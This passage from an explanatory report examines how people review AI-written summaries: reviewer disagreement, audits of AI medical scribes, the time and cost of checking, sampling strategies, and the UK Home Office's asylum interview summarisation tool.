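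Ding and colleagues argue that the labels "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently, and replace them with two narrower ones. A sentence is "out-dependent" if the source supports it only when combined with outside knowledge, and the annotator has to cite a web page as proof. It is "ambiguous" if it has two plausible readings that would get different labels. In one of their examples, the source says that Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket and the summary says that he won the Masters golf tournament. Golf fans know that these mean the same thing, so whether the sentence looks supported depends on the reader. Under the new rules, it is out-dependent whoever reads it.

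This is an improvement because it separates two questions. People can check where a statement came from, and an organization can decide once for everybody whether such a statement is welcome. The second question affects a lot of text. In the new labels, about 9% of sentences were out-dependent. For GPT-5, 6% were plainly unfaithful and another 16% fell into one of the two disputed categories, so its error rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on whether the disputed categories count as errors.

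With narrower definitions, people still disagree about some cases. In another example, Turkey insisted that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changed this to Syrian airspace. The *FaithBench* annotators all called the change an unwanted hallucination. Ding and colleagues call the case ambiguous because of the word "its", but most readers would surely take "its" to mean Turkey's.

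In medicine, the largest disputes are about inference. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge check notes written from 100 consultations. When it accepted only what the transcript stated, it flagged an average of 35.2% of the claims. When it also accepted reasonable clinical inferences and could look up medical terms, it flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged. The researchers conclude that the stricter method mostly penalizes good medical reasoning.

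They work for Augnito, a company that makes clinical documentation software, so the lower figure suits them. The similar averages also don't show that the judge and the people flagged the same claims. And a reasonable inference can still make the record false. The looser rule allows a note to say that an ulcer is likely if a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, even if the doctor never said so. The doctor may well agree, but a colleague who reads the note will think the doctor reached that conclusion, when it came from the software.

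### One set of notes, very different error rates

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), an audit by the team that tested AI judges on omissions, measured how much the standard matters. It put 142 simulated or scripted consultations, with no real patients, through three commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Of the 565 notes they produced, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. Some notes on telephone calls described a physical examination. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note gave the name of a chemotherapy drug instead.

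The reviewers were mostly AI models. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 candidates passed its filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every candidate, with a third model deciding when they disagreed, and the models upheld 618 of them.

The researchers then took 1,295 of the candidates, from 115 notes, and changed only the review instruction. Under the strict version, the model had to reject a candidate if rejection was at all defensible or if it was in doubt. Under the lenient version, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even for something "minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

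| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to decide | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same model, with the same notes and transcripts, upheld more than eight times as many errors under the lenient instruction as under the strict one. It kept all 134 errors that the strict panel had upheld and added 889. The two standards therefore differed only in how many of the less clear errors they counted. The share upheld rose most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% to 88.5%.

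Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician among the authors confirmed 20 of 21 upheld errors, and a clinician with no other role in the study confirmed 12 of 12. They also reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be errors. Their standard therefore seems looser than the panel's, and by it more than 31.3% of the notes would probably have an error. However, they rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever the software flagged.

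The 31.3% figure also depends on the setup. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and the rate is 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded. The authors' company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI. The audit didn't test its products, but such a company benefits when buyers worry about how vendors measure errors. Composo has published its instructions and findings, but not the notes.

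### Contradictory corrections

Disagreement between reviewers does more damage when their corrections go back to the model. If one doctor deletes explanations like the remark about warfarin and another adds them, no prompt can satisfy both. If their corrections become training data and each doctor reviews half of the summaries, the model ends up roughly where it started, and both keep making the same edits. If one reviews more summaries than the other, the model will learn that doctor's preference.

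DeFacto suggests that reviewers could disagree even about one-sentence news summaries. Two workers who judged the same summary chose the same sentence of the article as evidence only 44% of the time, and the wording of their instructions for fixing the summary overlapped by about half. Two instructions can describe the same change in different words, so the real disagreement was smaller, but it occurred even though the workers had a shared set of templates.

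A change of reviewers can also look like a change in the model. If a hospital replaced its reviewers, and the old and new ones differed as much as the models in the audit did, the share of summaries marked as having an error could fall from 96.5% to 27.8% with no change to the software.

For the same reason, error rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their audit, while earlier studies of AI-written notes put the share between 54% and 86%. The lower share may not mean that their scribes omitted less, because the strict panel upheld only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6% of those from the search for fabricated content. Fox and colleagues also found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the one earlier study that counted this way.

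Comparisons within a study are safer, but they can still depend on the standard reviewers use. Under the strict standard, the share of candidates upheld was about 4.5 times as high for the worst of the three scribes as for the best. Under the lenient one, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes changed places. Applying the same standard to notes that people wrote helps put the AI error rate in context. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

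### Checklists, severity scales and tiebreaks

Savkov and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by giving every reviewer the same list of facts. One clinician listened to each of 20 consultations and wrote down everything the patient and doctor said, relevant or not. Three other clinicians then checked an AI-written note against the list instead of the recording. They had practiced on two examples and discussed every disagreement.

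The researchers compared the results with *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), in which clinicians worked from recordings without a checklist. Alpha for the number of incorrect statements in a note was 0.73 with the checklist and 0.54 without it. For the number of missing facts, it was 0.97 with the checklist and 0.37 without it. The studies used different consultations and numbers of reviewers, and the training may have helped as much as the checklist. Two reviewers can also count the same number of missing facts but have different facts in mind. When Savkov and colleagues compared verdicts on individual facts, alpha was 0.74.

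Reviewers who share a checklist can all make the same mistake if the checklist is wrong. To test for this, the clinicians listened to the recordings afterward, and they changed their judgments of 3.9% of the statements in the notes. Most of the changes were from incorrect to correct, because the checklist had left something out. This is a small drawback given the gain in agreement. But the checklist helped less with agreement on how important the statements were. Alpha was only 0.52 when the clinicians rated them as critical, non-critical or irrelevant.

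Reviewers also disagree about how severe an error is. In the scribe audit, an AI model used a written guide to grade each upheld error as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the two clinicians regraded the ones they had confirmed. Their grades matched the model's in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. But all seven disagreements were about whether an error was critical, the distinction a hospital would care about most. The physician author moved four errors up to critical, and the independent clinician moved three down from critical. The clinicians graded different errors, so their grades can't be compared directly, but a scale can be fairly reliable overall and still be unreliable for deciding which errors someone has to act on.

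The third common remedy is to have two reviewers and a third who decides when they disagree. The audit's two AI reviewers agreed on 86.2% of the candidates, but kappa was only 0.44 because both rejected most candidates and so would often have agreed by chance. The third model settled the other 812. In the sample of 1,295, adding the second and third models to Claude Opus 5 reversed 63 verdicts but raised the share upheld only from 9.3% to 10.3%, a far smaller effect than that of the instruction. Human reviewers might gain more, since they can explain their reasoning to each other.

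A tiebreaker at least gives the developer one correction instead of two that conflict. If the tiebreaker also writes down the reason for each decision, reviewers who later disagree about a remark like the one on warfarin can look up the answer.

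## What review costs in time and staff

Second reviewers and tiebreakers make verdicts more consistent, but each one adds another person's hours. Even a single reviewer can spend more time on a draft than the draft saves. Review saves time overall only if

time to read the draft + time to check it + time to correct it < time to write the summary by hand

The Kyoto physicians were somewhat faster at editing discharge summaries than at writing them, but somewhat slower at editing referrals than at writing them.

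### Why a full check saves so little

Someone who writes a summary by hand has to read the source and then compose the text. A reviewer who wants to find every error in an AI-written draft, including omissions, has to read the source too. The draft therefore saves time only if reading and correcting it is quicker than writing a summary from scratch.

Suppose a patient's record takes 20 minutes to read, and a doctor needs another 6 minutes to write the summary. An AI draft takes 1 minute to read and 2 to correct. The doctor would spend 26 minutes without the draft and 23 minutes reading the full record and correcting the draft, so the draft saves only 3 minutes. A doctor who just looks up the draft's ten statements in the record, at half a minute each, finishes in 8 minutes but won't find what the draft left out.

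A full check saves no time for a doctor who wanted a summary to avoid reading the record, because reading the record alone takes only 20 minutes. The check saves time when other people rely on the result. If one person checks the summary and five colleagues then read it instead of the record, they spend 28 minutes between them instead of 100.

A doctor who has just treated the patient already knows much of what is in the source and can check the summary faster, but this carries the risks of reviewing from memory.

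### Timings from working clinics

Few studies measure how long review takes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In a primary care study, *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, revising the AI's note took 15.2% as long as the consultation, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit. The researchers had to discard more than 80% of their comparison recordings, so they couldn't reliably measure how long doctors spent typing without the tool.

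Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, estimated the times for 248 notes at a Melbourne hospital from word counts and typical typing and reading speeds:

| Task | Hours for 248 notes |
|---|---|
| Typing every note by hand | 17.4 |
| Generating the AI drafts | 0.7 |
| Reading the drafts | 3.1 |
| Editing the drafts | 6.5 |

By this estimate, the scribe saved 7.1 hours, or about 1.7 minutes per note. But the estimate doesn't include time for comparing the draft with the conversation. If doctors spent two minutes per note on that, they would spend more time with the scribe than without it. Of the doctors' 872 additions, 722 (83%) concerned things already in the transcript, which suggests that much of the editing supplied what the drafts had left out.

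In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) report on nine clinicians in Singapore who already used a scribe regularly. Observers in the consulting room timed their work. Documentation, including review and editing, took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 without it. Total time per patient was 13.2 minutes with it and 13.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

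A much larger American study compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with colleagues who didn't. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, or one minute per patient for a clinician who sees 16 patients in that time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that the largest reductions were among clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits.

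These savings of one or two minutes already account for the checking clinicians do now, so a noticeably more careful check could use them up. Clinicians may not realize how small the savings are. In the Stanford pilot, two thirds of the physicians felt that the tool saved them time, but epocrates reports measured savings of at most 2.9 minutes per summary.

Summaries of long records are harder to check than a scribe's notes, which come from a conversation the doctor has just had. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) found no clear time saving there either in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure. They averaged 9.45 minutes with the record and an AI summary, and 10.30 minutes with the record alone (*p* = 0.46). Physicians finished faster when they answered more of the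 questions from the summary alone, as one would expect if opening the record is what slows them down.

### Ninety-two minutes for one summary

Review takes far longer when researchers need a complete list of errors. In a 2024 study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, a healthcare AI company, GPT-4o and Llama-3 each summarized 50 detailed medical notes in about 500 words per note. Clinical Trials Arena reports that a well-trained clinician needed an average of 92 minutes to annotate one summary. At that rate, one person would need about 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to annotate all 100.

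The error counts in MedCity News' *How Often Do LLMs Hallucinate When Producing Medical Summaries?* (2024) add up to 769, which works out to an average of about 12 minutes of annotation per error. Many of the errors were probably minor, since Clinical Trials Arena reports that all 50 of GPT-4o's summaries contained something too general, but only 21 contained incorrect information.

Ninety-two minutes is a poor estimate of review time on a hospital ward, because an annotator has to mark and classify every error, while a doctor can delete a wrong sentence and move on. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students needed 12 to 18 minutes to annotate each summary. Summaries in the collection averaged 113 words and sources 552, so reading both once would take less than three minutes at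 the speed Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed. Most of the time therefore went on comparing and labeling, yet the two students independently made only 59% of the same annotations on the AI summaries.

The Mendel study tested automatic detectors as a way to reduce the time and staff needed for review. One was the company's own product, Hypercube, which extracts facts from the record and reasons about them using medical knowledge bases. According to Clinical Trials Arena, it overestimated the number of hallucinations but also found some that the experts had missed. Mendel (2024) suggests using it as a first step before expert review. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its announcement gives no rates for false alarms or missed errors.

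False alarms may matter less than they seem to. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a detector on AI summaries, only 13% of its flags matched a real hallucination, so an expert would need to check about eight flags to find one. If each flag took half a minute, that would be four minutes per hallucination. The study's two annotators spent a total of 40 hours finding 114 hallucinations, or about 21 minutes per hallucination. The bigger problem was that GPT-4 found only 21.5% of the hallucinations. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same trade-off applies to newer detectors.

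### The cost of finding a rare error

Everyday review looks cheap per note, but most of that time goes on text that is fine. The cost of each hallucination found is

minutes per note ÷ (sentences per note × share of sentences hallucinated × detection rate)

An illustration needs four assumptions:

- A note has 20 sentences.
- Hallucinations occur in 1.47% of sentences, the average that Asgari and colleagues found in GPT-4's notes.
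- Checking takes three minutes per note, roughly enough to read a short source and its summary once.
- Reviewers find 55% of hallucinations, the overall detection rate in the pediatric trial.

The average note then contains 0.29 hallucinations. Reviewers spend about 10 minutes for each one present and about 19 for each one they find. The next table adds the rates for Asgari and colleagues' worst configuration and the best of their structured prompts, with the other assumptions unchanged:

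| Sentences hallucinated | Hallucinations per note | Minutes per hallucination present | Minutes per hallucination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.47% | 0.29 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.4% | 0.08 | 38 | 68 |

As drafts improve, reviewers spend more time finding each remaining error, and more still finding each serious one. If 44% of hallucinations are major, as in Asgari and colleagues' study, reviewers at the middle rate spend about 42 minutes for each major one they find.

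A hospital that produced 1,000 such notes a day would need 50 hours of checking daily, or six to seven full-time reviewers. They would find about 162 hallucinations and miss 132. At an assumed $100 an hour, each one found would cost about $31. Whether that is worth paying depends on how serious the error is, which could range from a harmless adjective to a mistake that leads to a wrong operation. Reviewers would also find some omissions in the same three minutes per note, so the cost per error found is lower.

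However, cost per error found is a dangerous target. If the hospital cut checking to one minute per note, each hallucination found would cost less than before as long as the detection rate stayed above about 18%. The hospital could therefore report more efficient review while leaving four out of five hallucinations in its records.

### Who gives feedback

Having doctors evaluate only some of the drafts limits the staff time that review takes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. An AI scribe drafted 7,545 notes for 31 volunteer physicians, who evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). The physicians recorded whether a draft omitted, invented or misattributed anything or showed bias, and rated how dangerous each error would be if left uncorrected.

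Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, not counting the time to read the note. The researchers asked each physician for 20 evaluations and sent regular reminders, but the median physician completed 11. An even shorter form probably wouldn't have helped much.

The volunteers were early adopters and may have been unusually careful or tolerant of mistakes. Some used the scribe for 10 notes and others for as many as 809, but most evaluated about a dozen, so the heaviest users' notes were probably underrepresented. Busy days, when drafts may be worst and physicians may check them least, may also have been underrepresented. But a physician annoyed by a bad draft has more reason to fill in the form. These biases work in different directions, and it's unclear from the 356 evaluations which was larger.

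The physicians found an error with a severity of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 19 of the evaluated drafts (5.3%). If the sample was representative, about 400 of all 7,545 drafts had such an error, with a range of roughly 260 to 620 from sampling error alone. Nearly all of these would be in notes that nobody evaluated. The physicians may have corrected many of them before signing, but the evaluations don't show how many.

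A sample can also miss a rare type of error entirely. If the scribe confused two similar drug names once in every 1,000 notes, there would be a 70% chance that none of the 356 sampled notes contained the mistake, although seven or eight notes in the full set probably would.

The count would have included only errors that physicians noticed, even if the sample had been representative. They evaluated notes on their own visits, typically about four hours later, and had no recording to check the notes against.

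Taylor and colleagues suggest also tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited, which was 14.9% among the 960 notes with data. Edit counts don't measure how well physicians are checking, but tracking them takes almost no work, so it is reasonable to use a sudden change as a signal to look more closely.

### Sources too long to read

Books are an extreme case of a source that takes too long to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) found that labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The researchers therefore had a model summarize short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Labelers judged each summary only against the text it was based on. For a short section, they needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text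 and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries.

This method can't catch errors that are invisible within a single section. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler with the same passage would have had no reason to object. A labeler also couldn't know that a seemingly trivial detail would solve the mystery 200 pages later. OpenAI still had two people read each of 40 books to judge the finished summaries, which is about 960 hours of reading at 12 hours per book.

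When hospital software links each statement in a summary to a single note, a statement may match its note and still be wrong because a later note corrected it.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so they didn't have to pay for the reading. For each of 26 books, one reader judged the claims in five AI summaries, with the full text available for reference. This took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, or $40 per summary. The readers found 247 unfaithful claims at a total cost of $5,200, or about $21 per claim. If they had needed 12 hours to read each book first, the work would have taken about twice as long.

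Even readers who knew the book found some claims hard to check. They struggled to cite evidence for claims about themes or style, and one said that an accurate citation would be the whole book. They marked up to 4% of a model's claims as impossible to verify. About half of the unfaithful claims analyzed required indirect reasoning to refute, so a search for one contradictory sentence would probably have missed them.

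The closest equivalent in a hospital is a doctor who has followed the patient for years. A summary would be most useful for a patient who arrives with a thick file from another hospital, but that patient has no such doctor.

### Spending ten hours of expert time

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 AI notes a week and ten hours of expert time to check them. Under the earlier assumptions, the notes contain 294 hallucinations. The experts could read a random sample of 200 notes, read the 200 that seem riskiest, such as those for patients with long stays and many drugs, or spend 36 seconds on the medication section of every note.

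A comparison needs three more assumptions: that the riskiest 200 notes contain 40% of the hallucinations, that medication sections contain 11.7% of them (the share of the Melbourne doctors' edits made in that section), and that reviewers still find 55% of the hallucinations in whatever they check.

| Use of ten hours | Hallucinations found | Of these, in medications |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 200 notes | 32 | 4 |
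| The 200 riskiest notes | 65 | 8 |
| Medication section of all 1,000 notes | 19 | 19 |

Checking only medications finds the fewest hallucinations, but it may still prevent the most harm. It prevents more harm than the random sample if an average medication error does at least twice as much harm as an average error elsewhere, and more than the risk-based review if it does at least five times as much. A wrong dose of warfarin could easily do more than five times as much harm as an average error elsewhere when most of those errors are clumsy descriptions of symptoms. However, checking only medications would never find the "right wrist" error.

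Physicians seem to look beyond a summary more for some questions than others, even without instructions. When Verma and colleagues gave physicians a summary, they relied on it alone for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures, 51.7% of those about doses of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid), and 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. The physicians may have been more careful about drugs, or the summaries may have covered those questions badly.

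The figure for risk-based review depends on whether reviewers can predict where errors will occur. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) describes hallucinations in summaries of patient-clinician conversations as rare and random. If that is true of a hospital's notes, the 200 rated riskiest would contain only about 20% of the hallucinations, and reviewers would find 32, the same as in a random sample. They could still choose the notes in which an error would do the most harm.

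The random sample prevents the least harm in this example, but it is the only one of the three that shows how often notes overall contain errors that reviewers can find. It works only if someone other than the reviewers picks the notes and the reviewers check all of them. The hospital could use nine hours a week to check medications, which still allows 32 seconds per note, and the tenth hour to read 20 random notes. After a year, it would have read about 1,000 random notes, enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

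## Human review in practice: asylum interview summaries in the United Kingdom

The British government now relies on human review of AI summaries in asylum cases, where mistakes can be as serious as in medicine. The Home Office, the interior ministry, decides whether people who ask for asylum can stay in the country. The main evidence is often an interview in which the claimant explains why they fear going home, and the transcript can be 50 pages or longer. The caseworker who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview, so unlike a doctor who has just treated a patient, they may know only what is in the file.

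The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool writes short summaries of asylum interview transcripts for caseworkers. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization that wants the Home Office to stop using the tool.

Suppose a man says in his interview that police detained his brother in March and came looking for him in May. A summary might state that police detained the man himself in March, which is an intrinsic error. This error could make him seem to contradict his other evidence, and caseworkers look for inconsistencies when they judge whether to believe a claimant. The summary might also leave out the police visit in May, which could be his main reason for being afraid.

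### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a small pilot of the summarization tool, which the department ran and evaluated between May and December 2024. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, according to the Home Office's written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (2026). Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

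Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, according to the Home Office. These figures imply that a review took about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and 49 with one.

The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is probably six people, because only 26 answered the survey after the first phase, a response rate of 43%. The evaluators left out the replies to the second survey, which six people answered. All these users saw only summaries that the specialists had already approved, so their answers are a poor guide to how confident people would be in unchecked ones.

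The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the test was weak. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned, the Home Office seems to have checked only whether the proportions of cases with each outcome were similar with and without the tool. Wrong refusals and wrong grants of asylum could cancel out in such a comparison. With 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points could also be due to chance. The specialists had removed the worst summaries, so the pilot couldn't show how those would have affected decisions.

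### Who checks the summaries now

Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that the tool had gone into regular use the day before. An MP had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted. The department was still working out how to evaluate the tool and collect feedback. Norris didn't mention any check of the summaries before caseworkers use them.

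The government says the summary is only an aid and that a person makes every decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide claims and can't use the AI tools "in isolation". This resembles the case for expert review in medicine, but the doctors in the Kyoto trial had to correct a draft and produce a finished document. A caseworker has to produce a decision, and can do so without correcting any errors in the summary.

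Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers don't have to verify the summary against the transcript. This doesn't contradict the minister, since caseworkers can read both documents without comparing them. A caseworker who reads the summary on Monday and the transcript on Tuesday has followed the rule, but may not notice that the two differ on who was detained. The regular quality checks wouldn't reveal the discrepancy either, because they cover how the evidence was handled, not whether the summary is accurate.

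Home Office specialists check some summaries after the fact. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that they had checked 203, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The figures come from the Home Office's reply to a freedom of information request. Open Rights Group's full report has the same sample and failure rate (22%), according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from EIN, a British immigration law network.

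| | Pilot, 2024 | Regular use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All, before use | 203, or about 0.3% by Open Rights Group's estimate |
| Reason for rejecting a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or inconsistent |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at the first check |
| Check on all other summaries | None needed | The caseworker |

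The 0.3% is a rough estimate. It divides the 203 summaries by about 70,000 cases, which is four months at the Home Office's average of 17,515 a month. The true share is probably higher, because the tool was in use for only about three of those months and some of the cases may not have involved a summary. Even at 1%, specialists would check only ten of every 1,000 summaries. If 22% of all summaries would fail, the specialists would find about two of the 220 failures in every 1,000.

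A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to be informative. If the specialists chose it at random, the failure rate for all summaries would be between 17% and 28%. Open Rights Group's finding that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries therefore goes too far. However, checking a sample doesn't protect claimants whose summaries aren't in it.

### What "failed" means

According to the Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a consistency score of 2 or below. An accurate summary could therefore fail because it was vague or badly organized, so the 45 failures may not all be hallucinated summaries.

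A summary could also pass despite a serious omission. One of the five criteria on the specialists' form is relevance, or whether the summary includes the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth points out that a low score for relevance can't make a summary fail. If the summary of the man's interview left out the police visit in May but was otherwise clear and accurate, it could pass. A specialist might still reject it as a poor guide to the case, but the rules don't require this. The Home Office may have reasoned that omissions matter less if caseworkers read the whole transcript, but the test ought to guard against cases where they don't.

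Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags get a second review. Of the 56 that had one, 30 failed again. Open Rights Group gives this as a second failure rate of 15% (30 of 203), and argues that both this and the first rate of 22% are well above the pilot's 9%. The gap between 9% and 22% is too large to be chance in a random sample, but it doesn't show that the tool got worse. The pilot's specialists rejected summaries for missing information, while the later ones could reject them for being unhelpful. Such a change of standard can have a large effect. In the audit of AI scribes, the same model reported errors in more than three times as many notes when the researchers told it to count even minor or arguable errors.

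The second review also shows that the specialists' verdicts weren't very stable. Nearly half of the summaries they reviewed again didn't fail the second time, though some of these may have only been flagged, not failed, in the first review.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but the inbox received only seven reports in four months, while the specialists found 45 failures in just 203 summaries. Caseworkers may not have noticed the problems, may have thought them trivial, or may have been too busy to write. Illingworth takes the low number as evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries, which seems right. Anyone hoping to improve a tool through its users' corrections would also have very little to learn from seven reports.

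### Where the 23 minutes come from

Ministers say both that the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read everything. Illingworth replies that the pilot measured time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. In their legal opinion, the barristers make a similar argument. They can't see how the tool would save any time if caseworkers had to confirm every summary against the full transcript.

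This is a strong objection, but a summary could still make a full reading faster by showing the caseworker what to look for, so that they take fewer notes and don't have to go back to earlier pages. The Home Office's phrase "case-orientation aid" suggests that it has this in mind.

But the summaries in the pilot weren't well designed for that purpose. They didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because these references were missing. Caseworkers who read the transcript faster because they think they know what is in it are also more exposed to automation bias, and will find it harder to notice omissions from the summary.

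Reviewers also seem unlikely to read the longest interview transcripts in full. At an assumed 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading a 50-page transcript once takes an hour. That is longer than the average of 49 minutes with a summary, although 49 minutes would be enough for a shorter transcript. George Shirley, the Home Office's director of asylum operations, told LBC that it had used AI "to try and reduce that fact-finding time", which sounds more like replacing some of the reading than guiding it.

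The 23-minute saving also counts only the caseworker's time. A specialist who looks for omissions has to read the transcript too, and the pilot's figures suggest that caseworkers without a summary needed about 72 minutes to review one. Even if the specialist took half as long, the check would add 36 minutes of work to save 23. The pilot's full check would therefore probably fail the break-even condition in regular use, and it is hard to see how the Home Office could keep both that level of checking and the time saving.

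Caseworkers work under pressure. According to EIN, borders inspectors who examined asylum casework cited compressed training, limited quality assurance and a management focus on productivity. They found that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after only about 11 months. Many caseworkers are therefore probably new to both the law and the tool.

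Faster reading hasn't clearly led to faster decisions. Open Rights Group calculates that caseworkers have made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month on average since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy changes or the mix of cases could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tool slows caseworkers down. But other causes of delay can easily outweigh a saving of 23 minutes per case.

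### The person who knows the facts

The claimant could spot many errors in minutes, without rereading 50 pages. The man in the example knows that the police detained his brother, not him, and would probably notice if the summary left out the visit in May.

Claimants don't see the summary and aren't told that it exists, although they or their lawyers can obtain the transcript and the recording. The Home Office said in a reply quoted in the legal opinion that it won't tell claimants about the tool because the summary is an additional aid and caseworkers must still review the full transcript. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI.

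The barristers conclude that this is probably unlawful. They argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tool and show them the summary, particularly because claimants are well placed to correct it. They add that data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The barristers were working for a campaign group, and a court might disagree.

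The barristers accept that a caseworker who uses the summary but properly considers the whole transcript has met the duty to take all the relevant evidence into account. They worry about caseworkers who rely on the summary instead. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether caseworkers consider the whole transcript in practice, and the barristers want the software to record whether they have opened the source material.

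There are practical objections to showing claimants the summary. Some might dispute statements that are accurate but unhelpful to their case. Many would need an interpreter. The road-sign experiment also suggests that reading a wrong summary can change what a person remembers, which would be especially unfair to someone who might later have to repeat their account to a judge. Requiring claimants to cite a passage in the transcript or recording for each correction would resolve most of the first objection and might reduce the risk to memory. It would also give the caseworker something specific to check.

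Claimants who are refused receive a written decision and can usually appeal. If the decision wrongly says that police detained the man in March, he or his lawyer can point out the mistake. If it never mentions the visit in May, they can also object, but they can't tell whether the caseworker rejected that evidence or never noticed it because the summary left it out. The appeal also comes after a wrong refusal has begun to do harm. It costs about £4,000, according to a report in The Times that the legal opinion cites.

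### What nobody outside the Home Office can tell

The published figures don't separate hallucinations from omissions. The pilot's 9% combines inaccurate summaries with incomplete ones, and the later 22% combines inconsistent summaries with unhelpful ones. The figures therefore don't show whether the tool's main problem is hallucination, which a caseworker could catch by looking up each statement in the transcript, or omission, which requires reading the whole transcript. Both figures might also count a summary with a wrong date the same as one with an invented arrest.

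In *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), Open Rights Group notes that nobody has published how the pilot's errors were distributed by nationality, language or case complexity. Summaries of interviews conducted through an interpreter might contain more errors, for example, because the transcripts are harder to follow. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test for differences in outcome across all characteristics, and recommended monitoring after the rollout.

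Above all, the figures don't show how often an error in a summary changes a decision. The effect could be very small if caseworkers read transcripts as carefully as the rules require. But if they mostly rely on the summary, even rare omissions could lead to wrong refusals. The Home Office could find out by comparing the transcript, summary and written decision for a random sample of decided claims. This would show how many errors the summaries contained and how many appeared in the reasons for the decision. Reviewers would also need to look for important facts missing from both the summary and the decision.

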